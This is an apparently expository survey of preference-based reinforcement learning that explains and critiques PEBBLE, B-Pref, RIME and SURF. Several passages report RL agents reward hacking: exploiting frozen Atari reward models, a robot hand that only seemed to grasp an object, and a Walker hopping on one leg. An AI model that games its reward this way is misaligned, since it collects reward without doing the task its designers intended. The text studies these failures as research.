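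Ibarz and colleagues traced the problem partly to timing, because the reward model may give reward slightly too early or for slightly too long. An agent that can trigger the early reward repeatedly never has to complete the action that scores points. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from the same year, reproduces the plots of learned reward against score and lists Hero among the games where the two agreed closely over 1,000 timesteps. Evidently, a new agent that played differently could still exploit a reward model that had matched the score well on another agent's play.

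*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also explains that continued labelling helps because the exploit appears in the agent's clips, so labellers can correct it. They could not do this for the 2017 Pong agents that received all their labels at the start.

Ibarz and colleagues chose their queries at random, which had worked as well as disagreement sampling and may be an advantage here. Under random choice, an exploit appears in queries as often as in play, even if the reward model is confident about it. If the exploit fills 30% of the agent's play, a random pair has a 42% chance of comparing it with something else. By the end of a run, the schedule provided only about five labels per 100,000 timesteps, so about two of these would count against the exploit, and the correction would take time. During ordinary training, the researchers saw the score drop temporarily while the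 predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors.

Ibarz et al. found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that continued feedback is effective at preventing it in Atari games. That conclusion depends on the labeller recognizing the exploit. An oracle always detects it because it reads the game's score, but people can miss it, as they did in 2017 when they approved of a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Continued labelling also corrects behaviour only after it has happened. This is harmless in a video game, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that some mistakes by a physical robot are too harmful to make even once.

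Later experiments with frozen reward models have given mixed results outside Atari. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for the simulated cheetah with 2,000 labels from a simulated teacher. They varied how long the original agent trained while the labels came in, from 1 million to 8 million timesteps. For each training length, they trained ten reward models, froze them, and trained five new agents on each. When the original agents trained for longer, they performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

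They suggested this happens because a well-trained agent supplies mostly clips of fast running, so the reward model learns little about the slow, clumsy movement that every new agent starts with. In a small grid world, averaging five reward models removed the failures, because a spurious high reward in one model rarely appeared in the others. Ibarz and colleagues had used a single reward model, so averaging might have helped them too, but McKinney and colleagues cautioned that the failures in Atari may have a different cause.

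A frozen reward model can still work. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reused reward models to train new agents on simulated two-legged and four-legged walkers. Depending on the number of labels, the new agents did worse than the original ones, matched them or beat them. When the reward models had also learned how the environment responds to actions, the new agents matched or beat the originals.

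*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human-style feedback to correct a hand-written reward in simulations of traffic control, blood sugar monitoring and a pandemic, and reports that new agents trained on the corrected reward were near-optimal. In the blood sugar task, however, performance deteriorated when the new agent trained for much longer than the original. A reward model that passes the test at one training length can therefore still fail at a longer one, because the agent has more chances to find an error.

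Brown and colleagues also used Atari in 2019, but they cut their clips from demonstrations ranked in advance, with no labelling while the agent learned. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) tested *PAWS*, a method for learning from clip comparisons, on simulated robot manipulation and locomotion instead.

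## 2021: PEBBLE reuses old experience and explores before asking

The robots in the 2017 experiments learned from each batch of experience and then discarded it. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argued that this wastes human time as well as simulated time. A slow learner keeps producing poor behaviour, so more of the person's limited comparisons are between two poor clips. Anyone answering queries during training also has to stay at the screen for longer.

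Off-policy learning avoids this waste but leaves outdated rewards in the replay buffer. PEBBLE therefore recalculates every stored reward whenever the reward model changes. It also has the agent explore on its own before anyone answers a query, so that the first clips show behavior worth comparing.

Ibarz and colleagues dealt with both problems differently in 2018. They calculated rewards only when the agent drew a batch, and they got the agent started with an expert's demonstrations, which PEBBLE does not need.

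### The training loop

PEBBLE trains the agent with *soft actor-critic* (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with two kinds of network. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value Q of an action, as DQN does. For each stored timestep, the critic learns to predict the target

r + γ × (Q(next observation, next action) − α log π(next action)),

where r is the stored reward, π is the probability density that the policy gives to the next action, and α sets the size of a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. The actor learns to choose actions with a high Q while staying somewhat random.

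The full procedure has five steps:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 timesteps, with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states as its only reward. All of this experience goes into the replay buffer.
2. In a feedback session, the program selects pairs of clips from the agent's experience and a teacher labels them.
3. Three reward models train on all the labels so far, with the Bradley-Terry model and cross-entropy loss from 2017.
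4. The program relabels the whole buffer with the new rewards.
5. The agent goes on acting and learning with SAC until the next feedback session, when the procedure returns to step 2.

*B-Pref*, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues published later that year, gives typical settings. With a budget of 2,000 labels on the two-legged Walker, the teacher answers 200 queries every 20,000 timesteps, so the labels run out after about 200,000 timesteps. Any further training uses a reward model that gets no new labels. On a robot-arm task with a budget of 20,000 labels, the teacher answers 100 queries every 5,000 timesteps, so the labels last for about a million timesteps.

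The same settings limit each predicted reward to between −1 and 1. Without this limit, the rewards could grow indefinitely with an oracle's error-free labels.

### What relabelling prevents

Suppose a four-legged robot lunges forward and lands awkwardly. Early in training, the teacher has compared lunges only with lying still, so the reward model gives the lunge a reward of 0.8. Later the teacher compares lunges with steady steps and prefers the steps. The reward for the lunge falls to 0.1, but the replay buffer still contains the old reward of 0.8.

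Suppose the state after the lunge is worth 5 and γ is 0.99, ignoring the bonus for unpredictable behaviour. With the outdated reward of 0.8, the critic learns a value of 0.8 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.75 for the lunge. With the current reward of 0.1, it learns 0.1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.05. If a steady step from the same position is worth 5.4, the agent lunges under the outdated reward and steps under the current one.

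The error also builds up over time, because the critic uses its own estimates of later values to calculate earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that the agent can repeat forever has a value of 0.8 / (1 − 0.99) = 80 if its reward is 0.8 per timestep, but only 10 if its reward is 0.1.

New experience corrects this only gradually. If 80% of the stored lunges have the old reward and 20% have the new one, the critic learns from an average reward of 0.66, which neither version of the reward model output. Relabelling changes all the lunges' rewards to 0.1 at once. The observations and actions remain valid because the simulator's physics hasn't changed.

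Relabelling takes only computing time. Ibarz and colleagues calculate rewards when they are used, which gives the agent the same numbers but repeats the calculation each time a timestep is drawn. In *B-Pref*'s Walker settings, each batch contains 1,024 timesteps. With one update per timestep, the agent draws about 20 million stored timesteps between feedback sessions, whereas relabelling a buffer of a million timesteps takes a million calculations.

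### Exploring before the first query

An untrained robot mostly lies twitching, so a teacher comparing two clips of it has little reason to prefer one. Comparing a clip of a robot on its back with one of a robot on its feet is much more useful, because the teacher's answer starts to separate the rewards for two different postures.

PEBBLE gets more varied clips by rewarding the agent for spreading its visits over as many different states as possible. The formal measure of this spread is the *state entropy*,

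H = −E[log p(s)],

where p(s) is how densely the agent's visits are packed around state s, and E is the average over the states it visits. The density is unknown, but distances between visited states give an estimate. Let d be the distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbour among N visited states. A ball of radius d around s then contains about k of them. In m dimensions the ball's volume is c × d^m for some constant c, so

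p(s) ≈ k / (N × c × d^m), and therefore −log p(s) ≈ m log d + a constant.

The constant and the factor m are the same for every state, so the program can drop them. The exploration bonus is simply

r = log d.

The bonus is −2.3 for a state whose k-th neighbour is 0.1 away, 0 at a distance of 1, and 1.6 at a distance of 5. As the agent revisits a region, neighbours accumulate there and the bonus shrinks, which makes other regions more attractive. Lee and colleagues measured distances to all states in the buffer and divided the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation.

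The bonus contains no information about the task, so it rewards an unusual way of falling over as much as an unusual way of standing up. A quantity with large numerical values, such as a fast-changing velocity, can also dominate the distance. These problems matter less than they would in a final reward, because exploration lasts only 10,000 timesteps and the teacher's labels then determine which of the discovered behaviours the agent keeps.

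The exploration phase also gives an off-policy agent experience it can reuse. Once the first labels arrive, the program replaces the exploration bonuses in the buffer with predicted rewards, and the agent can learn the task from that experience.

### Asking about close calls

PEBBLE normally chooses its queries by *entropy sampling*. The program draws a large number of random pairs, predicts the probability P that the teacher will prefer the first clip, and keeps the pairs with the highest value of

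−P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

This is the entropy of the predicted answer, which measures how hard the answer is to guess. It is 1 bit when P is 0.5, 0.47 bits when P is 0.9 and 0.08 bits when P is 0.99. Entropy sampling therefore favours pairs of clips that the reward model scores about equally.

Disagreement sampling, the rule from 2017, needs several reward models, while entropy sampling can work with one. But one model's prediction of 0.5 doesn't show whether other models trained on the same labels would agree.

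Entropy sampling can waste questions, because a prediction of 0.5 may mean either that the reward model lacks information or that the two clips are equally good. If the clips are equally good, the teacher will probably call a tie, and the model learns nothing from the answer.

### Matching the true reward with an oracle's labels

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on Cheetah, Walker and the four-legged Quadruped, three walking and running tasks from DeepMind's Control Suite. An oracle answered the queries, and each result is an average of ten runs. The agents received measurements such as joint positions and velocities, not images.

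For comparison, the researchers built a new version of the 2017 method. They kept its reward learning and disagreement sampling but replaced its reinforcement learning algorithm with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a newer on-policy method that also limits how much each update can change the policy. PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 labels, and the PPO version received 1,400 or 2,100.

With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. The PPO version did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with larger label budgets. Comparing each method with its own algorithm trained on the true reward matters because SAC usually needs fewer timesteps than PPO to learn these tasks, whatever the source of the reward. Comparing the two methods' scores directly would overstate the benefit of PEBBLE's use of labels, since part of its advantage comes from SAC.

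The label counts alone don't show progress since 2017. Christiano and colleagues' robots used 700 labels, half of PEBBLE's largest budget here, to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning, but they learned different tasks and were compared with TRPO rather than SAC. The evidence for PEBBLE's efficiency comes from the experiments in which PEBBLE and the 2017 method learned the same tasks.

These experiments changed the reinforcement learning algorithm, the exploration phase and the rule for choosing queries all at once. To separate their effects, the researchers added exploration to the PPO version, which improved its results on Quadruped and Walker. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues gave both methods the exploration phase and disagreement sampling. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, with the largest gains on robot-arm tasks, so off-policy learning with relabelling seems to account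 for much of its advantage.

### Robot arms and much larger label budgets

The 2021 paper also tested PEBBLE on six Meta-World tasks, including opening a drawer, opening a window and pressing a button. PEBBLE's success rates matched those of SAC trained on the true reward, and it outperformed the PPO version on every task. But these arm tasks used far more labels than the walking tasks, with budgets of 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 labels for some and 25,000 or 50,000 for others.

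An oracle answers instantly, but at the three to five seconds per query that contractors took in 2017, a person would need two to three and a half hours to give 2,500 labels and 42 to 69 hours to give 50,000. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), which presents a later method built on PEBBLE, lists a budget of 2,500 labels for opening a window. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) gave a figure of 25,000 for opening a drawer and called it impractical for a single task.

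Hejna and Sadigh also note that some arm tasks are hard to teach this way partly because they have stages, and a teacher can't give useful feedback on a later stage until the agent has learned the earlier one. If the arm has never grasped a block, no clip shows it carrying the block to the right or the wrong place. Walking robots don't have this problem, because even a clumsy first step forward is better than none. The arm results show that an oracle's comparisons can replace the true reward on harder tasks than before, but with these budgets they don't show that a person could supply the labels.

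### Which parts mattered on Quadruped

The researchers ran the ablations on Quadruped, a complex four-legged robot. They started from a version with 1,400 labels but no relabelling or exploration, then added relabelling first and exploration second. Relabelling improved the results considerably. Exploration made learning faster and raised the final performance.

Lee and colleagues attributed the gain from exploration to the teacher seeing more varied behaviour, which leads to a better reward model. That is plausible, but exploration also gives the agent a policy that already moves and a buffer of varied experience. A test that showed the teacher the exploration clips but started the agent with a new policy and an empty buffer could have isolated the effect of the queries. The PPO version also gained from exploration, and because PPO can't reuse stored experience, that gain must have come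 from the clips, the policy or both.

Entropy sampling and disagreement sampling both did better than random choice on Quadruped, but not on Walker or Cheetah. On an easy task, random pairs may already provide most of the information the reward model needs. This may help explain why choosing queries by disagreement sometimes did no better than random choice in 2017 and 2018.

*B-Pref* extended the Quadruped comparison to *coverage sampling*, which picks pairs that differ as much as possible from one another. Coverage sampling did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. Lee and colleagues also counted ties, using a simulated teacher that declares a tie when two clips' summed rewards are close. Entropy and disagreement sampling produced more ties than the other rules but still led to higher returns, so their remaining queries must have been informative enough to make up for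 the ties.

The timing of the queries made less difference. PEBBLE uses the same number in every session, whereas the 2017 and 2018 experiments had the most at the start. *B-Pref* tested two other schedules with the same total number of queries. One started with sessions twice as large and then shrank them, and the other started with sessions half as large and then enlarged them. Neither brought a large gain in most environments.

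The last Quadruped ablation varied clip length. Longer clips worked better than single timesteps, as they had in 2017, and the researchers suggested that longer clips give the reward model more context. Like the earlier tests with an oracle, this one did not account for the extra time a person needs to judge a longer clip.

### Behaviours taught by people

In the last set of experiments, the researchers answered the queries themselves.

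| Robot | Behaviour | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | swinging the pole round like a windmill | 50 |
| Hopper | backflip | 50 |
| Quadruped | waving a front leg | 200 |
| Walker | walking on both legs | 200 |

The answers also controlled details, such as whether the pole learned to turn clockwise or anticlockwise and whether the Quadruped learned to wave its left or right front leg. This is good evidence that the labels determined the behaviour, because an agent that had merely fallen into an easy habit would be unlikely to produce both versions.

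The Walker experiment tested whether people could correct a flaw in a programmed reward. When the researchers trained the Walker on the benchmark's own reward, it reached the maximum score but moved on one leg. That reward is based on an upright body and forward speed, regardless of which legs the Walker uses. When they trained it with 200 human labels instead, it used both legs and moved more like a person.

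People prevented reward hacking here, but the conditions were favourable because the one-legged gait is easy to see in a short clip and the researchers knew what a natural walk should look like. The example also shows a limit of the oracle experiments. An oracle that used the benchmark's reward would not have penalized hopping on one leg, so an agent could match SAC's performance and still walk in a way nobody wanted.

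PEBBLE learned its backflip from 50 answers, while the 2017 hopper learned one from 900 queries. At the 2017 contractors' pace, 50 answers would take less than five minutes. This doesn't show that PEBBLE used labels eighteen times as efficiently, because the learning algorithm, the exploration phase, the choice of queries and the people answering them all differed, and there was no common measure of how good the flips were. The 2017 researchers also didn't report whether 50 or 200 labels would have been enough for their method. A controlled comparison would give both methods the same hopper, the same labellers and several label budgets, and have people judge the flips without knowing which method produced them.

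## 2021 onwards: testing with teachers who make mistakes

Nearly all of PEBBLE's scores came from an oracle, a simulated teacher that always picks the better clip, however small the difference. Two algorithms that do equally well with such a teacher may do very differently with a person. Papers also used different tasks and label budgets, which made their results hard to compare. Lee and colleagues built *B-Pref* to address both problems. Testing every new algorithm with people would have been too slow, so they kept the simulated teacher but had it make some of the mistakes people make.

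### How the simulated teacher answers

The teacher reads the true rewards of both clips and goes through four steps:

1. If even the better clip's summed reward is below a *skip threshold*, the teacher discards the query.
2. If the two sums differ by less than a *tie threshold*, the teacher calls a tie.
3. Otherwise, it chooses a clip at random, with probabilities that favour the better one.
4. With probability ε, it then gives the opposite answer.

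The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model with two extra constants. For clips of H timesteps, the score of a clip is

S = r₁γ^(H−1) + r₂γ^(H−2) + … + r_H,

and the probability that the teacher chooses the first clip is

P = exp(βS₁) / (exp(βS₁) + exp(βS₂)).

The *rationality constant* β sets how reliably the teacher picks the higher score. The *recency discount* γ reduces the weight of earlier timesteps, unlike the discount in reinforcement learning, which reduces the weight of later ones. The first two steps use plain sums without γ.

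Lee and colleagues defined six teachers, each of which differs from the oracle in at most one respect:

| Teacher | Setting | Human behaviour it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β unlimited, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | none |
| Stoc (stochastic) | β = 1 | uncertain judgement |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | pressing the wrong key |
| Skip | skip threshold above 0 | refusing to compare two bad clips |
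| Equal | tie threshold above 0 | calling close pairs a tie |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | remembering mainly the end of a clip |

Changing one setting at a time shows which fault causes the damage. A real person presumably has several faults at once, and the program can also combine them.

The Myopic teacher simulates an extreme form of forgetting. In a clip of 50 timesteps, the first timestep has a weight of 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, and the last ten have about 65% of the total weight. The teacher can therefore prefer a walker that stumbles at the start and recovers to one that walks well until it trips at the end.

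The thresholds for Skip and Equal grow with the agent's ability. Both are

(H / T) × average return × 0.1,

where T is the length of an episode. With clips of 50 timesteps, episodes of 1,000 and an average return of 800, the threshold is 4. An average clip from that agent has a summed reward of 40, so Equal calls a tie when two clips differ by less than a tenth of that. When the agent's return is only 50, the threshold is 0.25, and differences that Equal would later ignore still decide the answer. Skip discards a pair only if both clips fall below a tenth of the current average.

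Stoc's error rate depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose a task gives between 0 and 1 per timestep, and two 50-timestep clips average 0.80 and 0.82. Their sums differ by 1, so with β = 1 the teacher picks the worse clip 27% of the time. If the task's designer had used a scale from 0 to 10, the sums would differ by 10, and the teacher would be wrong about once in 22,000 queries. On a scale from 0 to 0.1, it would be wrong 47.5% of the time. Comparing Stoc's effects between tasks therefore partly reflects how their designers scaled the rewards. Mistake avoids this problem because it flips 10% of its answers on any scale, but it flips the answer to an obvious query as often as the answer to a close one.

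### Tasks, scores and label budgets

*B-Pref* has two walking tasks from the Control Suite, Walker and Quadruped, and two Meta-world tasks in which a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. Clips are 50 timesteps long for walking and 25 for the arm. Lee and colleagues used the success rate for the arm and the *normalised return* for the walkers. The normalised return is the average true return of the agent trained on labels divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so 0.8 means the first agent collected 80% as much reward as the second. They ran each setting ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results so that a single failed run can't distort the average.

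The label limits were 500, 1,000 or 2,000 for walking and 10,000 or 20,000 for the arm. Contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per query. At that rate, 500 labels would take 25 to 42 minutes, and 20,000 would take 17 to 28 hours.

Until the label budget runs out, the teacher also sees a much larger share of the agent's behaviour than in 2017, when people saw less than 1% of it. With the largest budget on Walker, the teacher answers 200 queries for every 20,000 timesteps the agent plays. Each query contains two clips of 50 timesteps, so the teacher watches 200 × 2 × 50 = 20,000 timesteps, as many as the agent plays. The same is true for the arm, with 100 queries of two 25-timestep clips for every 5,000 timesteps. Much of the increase comes from off-policy learning, which needs far less play.

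### What the faults did

PEBBLE still outperformed the PPO version of the 2017 method on most tasks, but both often did badly with Stoc and Mistake, the two teachers that give wrong answers at random. Lee and colleagues concluded that existing methods were fairly efficient with correct labels but needed new techniques to handle wrong ones.

The damage from the Mistake teacher seems to contradict the 2018 Atari tests, in which a similar error rate did little harm in most games. At least two differences could explain this. The Atari agents had 6,800 labels, so the many correct answers could outweigh the wrong ones. Ibarz and colleagues also designed their reward model to allow for random answers, whereas *B-Pref* used the plain loss.

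Lee and colleagues did try label smoothing on Walker with 500 labels from Mistake, and found only marginal gains over five runs. They described this as following the 2017 and 2018 work, but the earlier researchers had corrected the prediction instead of the label. The earlier correction would also have needed a different setting. If the teacher flips 10% of its answers, the probability of seeing the first clip preferred is

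0.9P + 0.1(1 − P) = 0.8P + 0.1,

not the 0.9P + 0.05 of 2017, which assumes 5% wrong answers. The experiment therefore says little about how well a matching correction would have worked.

*B-Pref*'s test of query rules may also make disagreement and entropy sampling look better than they would be with human teachers. On Quadruped, these two rules did best, even against two hybrids that first selected uncertain pairs and then chose a varied subset of them. But pairs on which the reward model is uncertain may also be hard for a person to judge, so these rules may collect a disproportionate share of wrong answers. Tests with the Mistake teacher can't reveal this problem, because its errors don't depend on the pair.

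### Ties can be better than forced choices

On Quadruped, agents did better with Equal and Skip than with the oracle, even though the oracle answers every query correctly. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with PEBBLE on four tasks, averaging five runs. The walking results are returns out of a maximum of 1,000, and the arm results are success rates.

| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
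|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Pressing a button | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Hammering | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |

The runs varied widely. On Quadruped, the standard deviation with Oracle was 194, more than the gap between Oracle and Equal, so five runs alone would not show that the difference is real. But the difference was in the same direction in *B-Pref*'s ten runs, and Equal and Skip were also ahead of Oracle on Walker and in hammering.

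Equal probably does better because its ties carry information about the size of the differences. Suppose the tie threshold is 4, and the true reward sums differ by 2 in one pair of clips and by 10 in another. An oracle gives a clear preference for both pairs, so training pushes the predicted sums apart in both. Equal labels the first pair a tie, which pulls its predicted sums together, and gives a clear preference only for the second. The reward model then learns that the second difference is larger. Ties also limit the scale of the predicted rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten would enlarge the small differences within tied pairs and raise the loss on them.

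*Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) uses this idea in a method that trains on ties and clear preferences together, with the aim of needing fewer labels. It was tested with the Equal teacher on ten walking and arm tasks. On eight of them, ties made up a relatively high share of the answers, so a method that discards ties would lose much of the teacher's feedback.

Results can be much worse if the teacher guesses instead of declaring a tie. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) tested a teacher who answered at random whenever two clips' returns differed by less than a set fraction of the larger one. With a fraction of 0.1, the teacher would guess between clips with returns of 45 and 41. As an agent improves, more of its clips are about equally good, so a growing share of the labels contains no information. On Walker, PEBBLE reached a return of only about 350. QPA, which draws its queries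 from the agent's latest behaviour, reached about 400.

PB² reached about 750. It trains three agents at once and rewards two of them for behaving in ways that a separate network can tell apart, as long as they still earn at least 90% of the third agent's learned reward. Clips from different agents then differ more, so fewer queries are answered at random. With a perfect oracle, PB² and QPA performed about equally, so a test without errors would not have shown PB²'s advantage.

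Driss and colleagues describe their teacher as following *B-Pref*'s Equal teacher, but Equal would have labelled these pairs as ties. In the table above, PEBBLE scored 931 on Walker with Equal. The two experiments differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much allowing ties helps, but it does suggest that forcing people to choose between similar clips is a bad idea.

### Filtering and flipping suspect labels

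Cheng and colleagues built RIME to handle wrong labels. It starts from PEBBLE and relies on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual errors. If most labels are right, a label that contradicts the half-trained reward model is more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with it.

When a label names one clip as better, its loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the reward model assigns to that answer. RIME trains on labels with a low loss and sets aside those with a higher one, but it reverses any label with a loss above 3 log 10 (about 6.9), which means that p is less than one in a thousand.

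The threshold for setting labels aside comes from a simple bound. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The reward model then gives the right answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong answer. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

−log(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2.

If ρ is 0.1, wrong labels have a loss of at least 2.35, far above the loss of any correct label. RIME estimates ρ from the labels it trusted in the previous update. Because correct labels on unfamiliar behaviour can also have a high loss, it adds a margin of three standard deviations of the losses, which shrinks to one standard deviation during training.

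If two clips have nearly equal predicted reward sums, the reward model gives each answer a probability of about one half, and the loss is about 0.69 whether the label is right or wrong. The bound therefore helps RIME recognize a mistake only when the reward model already clearly favors one clip.

A filter that relies on the reward model needs a reasonable one from the start, so RIME trains the reward model to predict the exploration bonus before the first query. PEBBLE resets the critic after the exploration phase, but RIME keeps it. Without this, the agent tends to lose the skills it gained while exploring.

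Cheng and colleagues compared the methods at five error rates from 10% to 30%. Averaged over these rates, RIME scored 838 on Walker against PEBBLE's 692, and 416 on Quadruped against 209. It pressed the button in 86% of attempts, compared with PEBBLE's 50%. The two were level on Cheetah. Methods that learn more from each label can also amplify labeling mistakes. SURF, which extends PEBBLE to save labels by having the reward model label extra pairs, fell to 211 on Walker.

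At an error rate of 30%, label smoothing failed again:

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| PEBBLE with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| PEBBLE without the highest-loss labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The third row shows a simpler filter, which drops a share of the labels that gradually rises to 30%. It provides much of the gain, and nearly all of it on Quadruped. RIME's parts also depend on each other. On Walker, the early training of the reward model raised the score from 431 to 483 by itself, and filtering and flipping without it raised the score to 457. Combining them raised it to 741.

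Even RIME needs more labels as errors become more frequent. With 500 labels on Walker, it scored 909 at an error rate of 10%, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the number of labels at 30% raised the score only to 741. This may be because random errors reduce the information in each answer. An answer carries at most one bit if the teacher makes no errors, but the maximum falls to 0.53 bits if the teacher flips 10% of answers at random, 0.28 at 20% and 0.12 at 30%. Going from 10% to 30% therefore cuts the maximum by a factor of about 4.5, and doubling the number of answers can't make up for that. For the hammering task at a 30% error rate, Cheng and colleagues used 80,000 labels, which would take a person 67 to 111 hours at the 2017 pace.

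An advantage measured at one error rate may also disappear at another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses comparisons to learn costs that a robot should avoid, and measures how far the learned cost distribution is from the true one. On a navigation task with correct labels, the distance was 16.8 for the new method and 42.7 for one based on the standard Bradley-Terry model. With 10% wrong labels, the distances were 36.8 and 60.1. With 30%, the new method was slightly worse, at 82.8 compared with 79.6.

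### Do random flips resemble human error?

Random flips imitate pressing the wrong key reasonably well. Ibarz and colleagues found mistakes in 5% to 10% of their human labels, so a 10% rate is also realistic for paid labellers with careful instructions. But researchers have also used the same scheme at much higher rates and for people with much less guidance. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses *B-Pref*'s noise scheme to make its simulated users more human, at two strengths that alter 16% and 28% of the labels.

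Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who knew nothing about robotics. The students compared clips of the one-legged hopper, and the researchers told them only that it should do backflips. Their answers contradicted OpenAI's hand-written backflip reward nearly 40% of the time. With RIME, the hopper still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels, and it did much better than with PEBBLE.

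The 40% of answers that disagreed with the hand-written reward were probably not random errors. If they were, each answer would convey at most 0.03 bits about the reward, or about three bits for all 100, which seems too little to teach a backflip, even to an agent that has already explored. The students probably disagreed with the reward mostly on close pairs, or had a different idea of a good flip. The reward is also a questionable standard, and some of the disagreements may have been good judgement, since OpenAI found that the reward produced less elegant flips than human feedback did.

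Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when errors depend on the clips. In one version, the teacher was more likely to be wrong when two clips were similar, measured by the distance between their observations and actions. In another, it was wrong on the pairs about which the reward model was least certain. The table shows RIME's average returns over five runs with 10% and 30% wrong labels:

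| Task | Random, 10% | Similar clips, 10% | Uncertain pairs, 10% | Random, 30% | Similar clips, 30% | Uncertain pairs, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 848 | 777 | 918 | 363 | 517 | 498 |
| Cheetah | 652 | 585 | 550 | 473 | 381 | 182 |
| Quadruped | 575 | 443 | 460 | 313 | 214 | 195 |

On Cheetah and Quadruped, both kinds of error did more harm than random flips. On Walker, random flips mostly did more harm. Li and colleagues tested eight kinds of clip-dependent error. At an error rate of 10%, these led to lower returns than random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons, but at 20% they did so in only 11. The standard deviations were often above 100, so many of the differences could be due to chance.

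Errors on uncertain pairs are hard for RIME because its filter depends on the reward model making confident predictions. They also corrupt the labels from which the reward model could have learned most. However, this version is an artificial model of people, because a labeller doesn't know which pairs the reward model is uncertain about, and early in training these may include pairs that a person would find easy.

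Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which uses disagreement between reward models to guide exploration. None of these three tries to correct labels. RIME came first in 6% of the settings on Cheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. With four methods, each would come first 25% of the time by chance, so RIME did better than an average competitor on Walker and Quadruped and clearly failed only on Cheetah. Cheng and colleagues had started with Mistake because it was among the most damaging of *B-Pref*'s teachers. They expected a solution to a hard case to carry over to easier ones, but the Cheetah results show that it doesn't always.

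In a further test, the teacher was Qwen 2.5 VL, a family of AI models that can describe and compare images. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model gave the wrong answer for 46% of pairs, but the agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 with random flips at the same rate. Most of the model's errors were on nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm. A larger model was wrong on 7% of pairs, and its agent did worse than with random flips (−158 against −22), though Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once. An error rate is therefore not very informative unless one also knows which pairs the teacher gets wrong.

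Researchers can collect real human labels once and reuse them instead of simulating a teacher. *PrefMoE* (2026) does this with crowdsourced answers about simulated walking robots, and includes a version of RIME among the methods it compares. Fixed labels make experiments with human judgements repeatable, but the labellers can't judge what a new agent does.

### What *B-Pref* leaves out

Lee and colleagues gave their agents joint positions and velocities instead of images. This separates reward learning from learning to interpret images, but it also removes a difficulty of the Atari experiments, where the reward model had to recognize events on a screen. A person watching a video can't read off the velocities that the simulated teacher uses.

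All four tasks have frequent rewards. If rewards were rare, most pairs of clips would contain none, and the teacher would have no basis for choosing. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, the oracle prefers the second clip unless the first is strictly better, so it would give a definite but meaningless answer to each of these queries. Anyone adapting the benchmark to such tasks would at least have to add ties, as Ibarz and colleagues did on Atari.

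*B-Pref* also doesn't test whether a learned reward still works when the robot's physics or starting position changes. An agent can score well while its reward model is still being updated with new labels, but that reward model can then fail when used to train a new agent, as happened in Atari in 2018.

The six teachers also all judge clips by the benchmark's own reward, so they would all have approved of the Walker in PEBBLE that moved on one leg. They may misjudge the reward or forget part of a clip, but their goal is never different from the benchmark's, unlike that of the Atari labellers who cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring.

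## 2022 to 2026: getting more from each label

RIME protects an agent from wrong labels. Most other extensions of PEBBLE treat the labels as correct and try to learn more from the same number of them. Some make extra training data from each label or steer the agent towards behaviour worth asking about. Others choose the pairs of clips differently, or use knowledge from other tasks and models.

### Extra training data from the same answers

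SURF, from 2022, enlarges the training set in two ways. It uses the reward model to label pairs that nobody has judged, and keeps the labels that the model predicts with high confidence. It also cuts shorter clips from the pairs people have labelled and gives each shorter pair the original answer.

A single machine-made label adds little when the reward model is already confident. If the model gives the first clip a probability of 0.99, training on that label produces a gradient of only 0.01 on each predicted reward. A human label on a pair that the model scored evenly produces a gradient fifty times as large. The machine-made label also repeats the model's existing prediction, right or wrong, which may explain why SURF did so badly when Cheng and colleagues gave it wrong labels.

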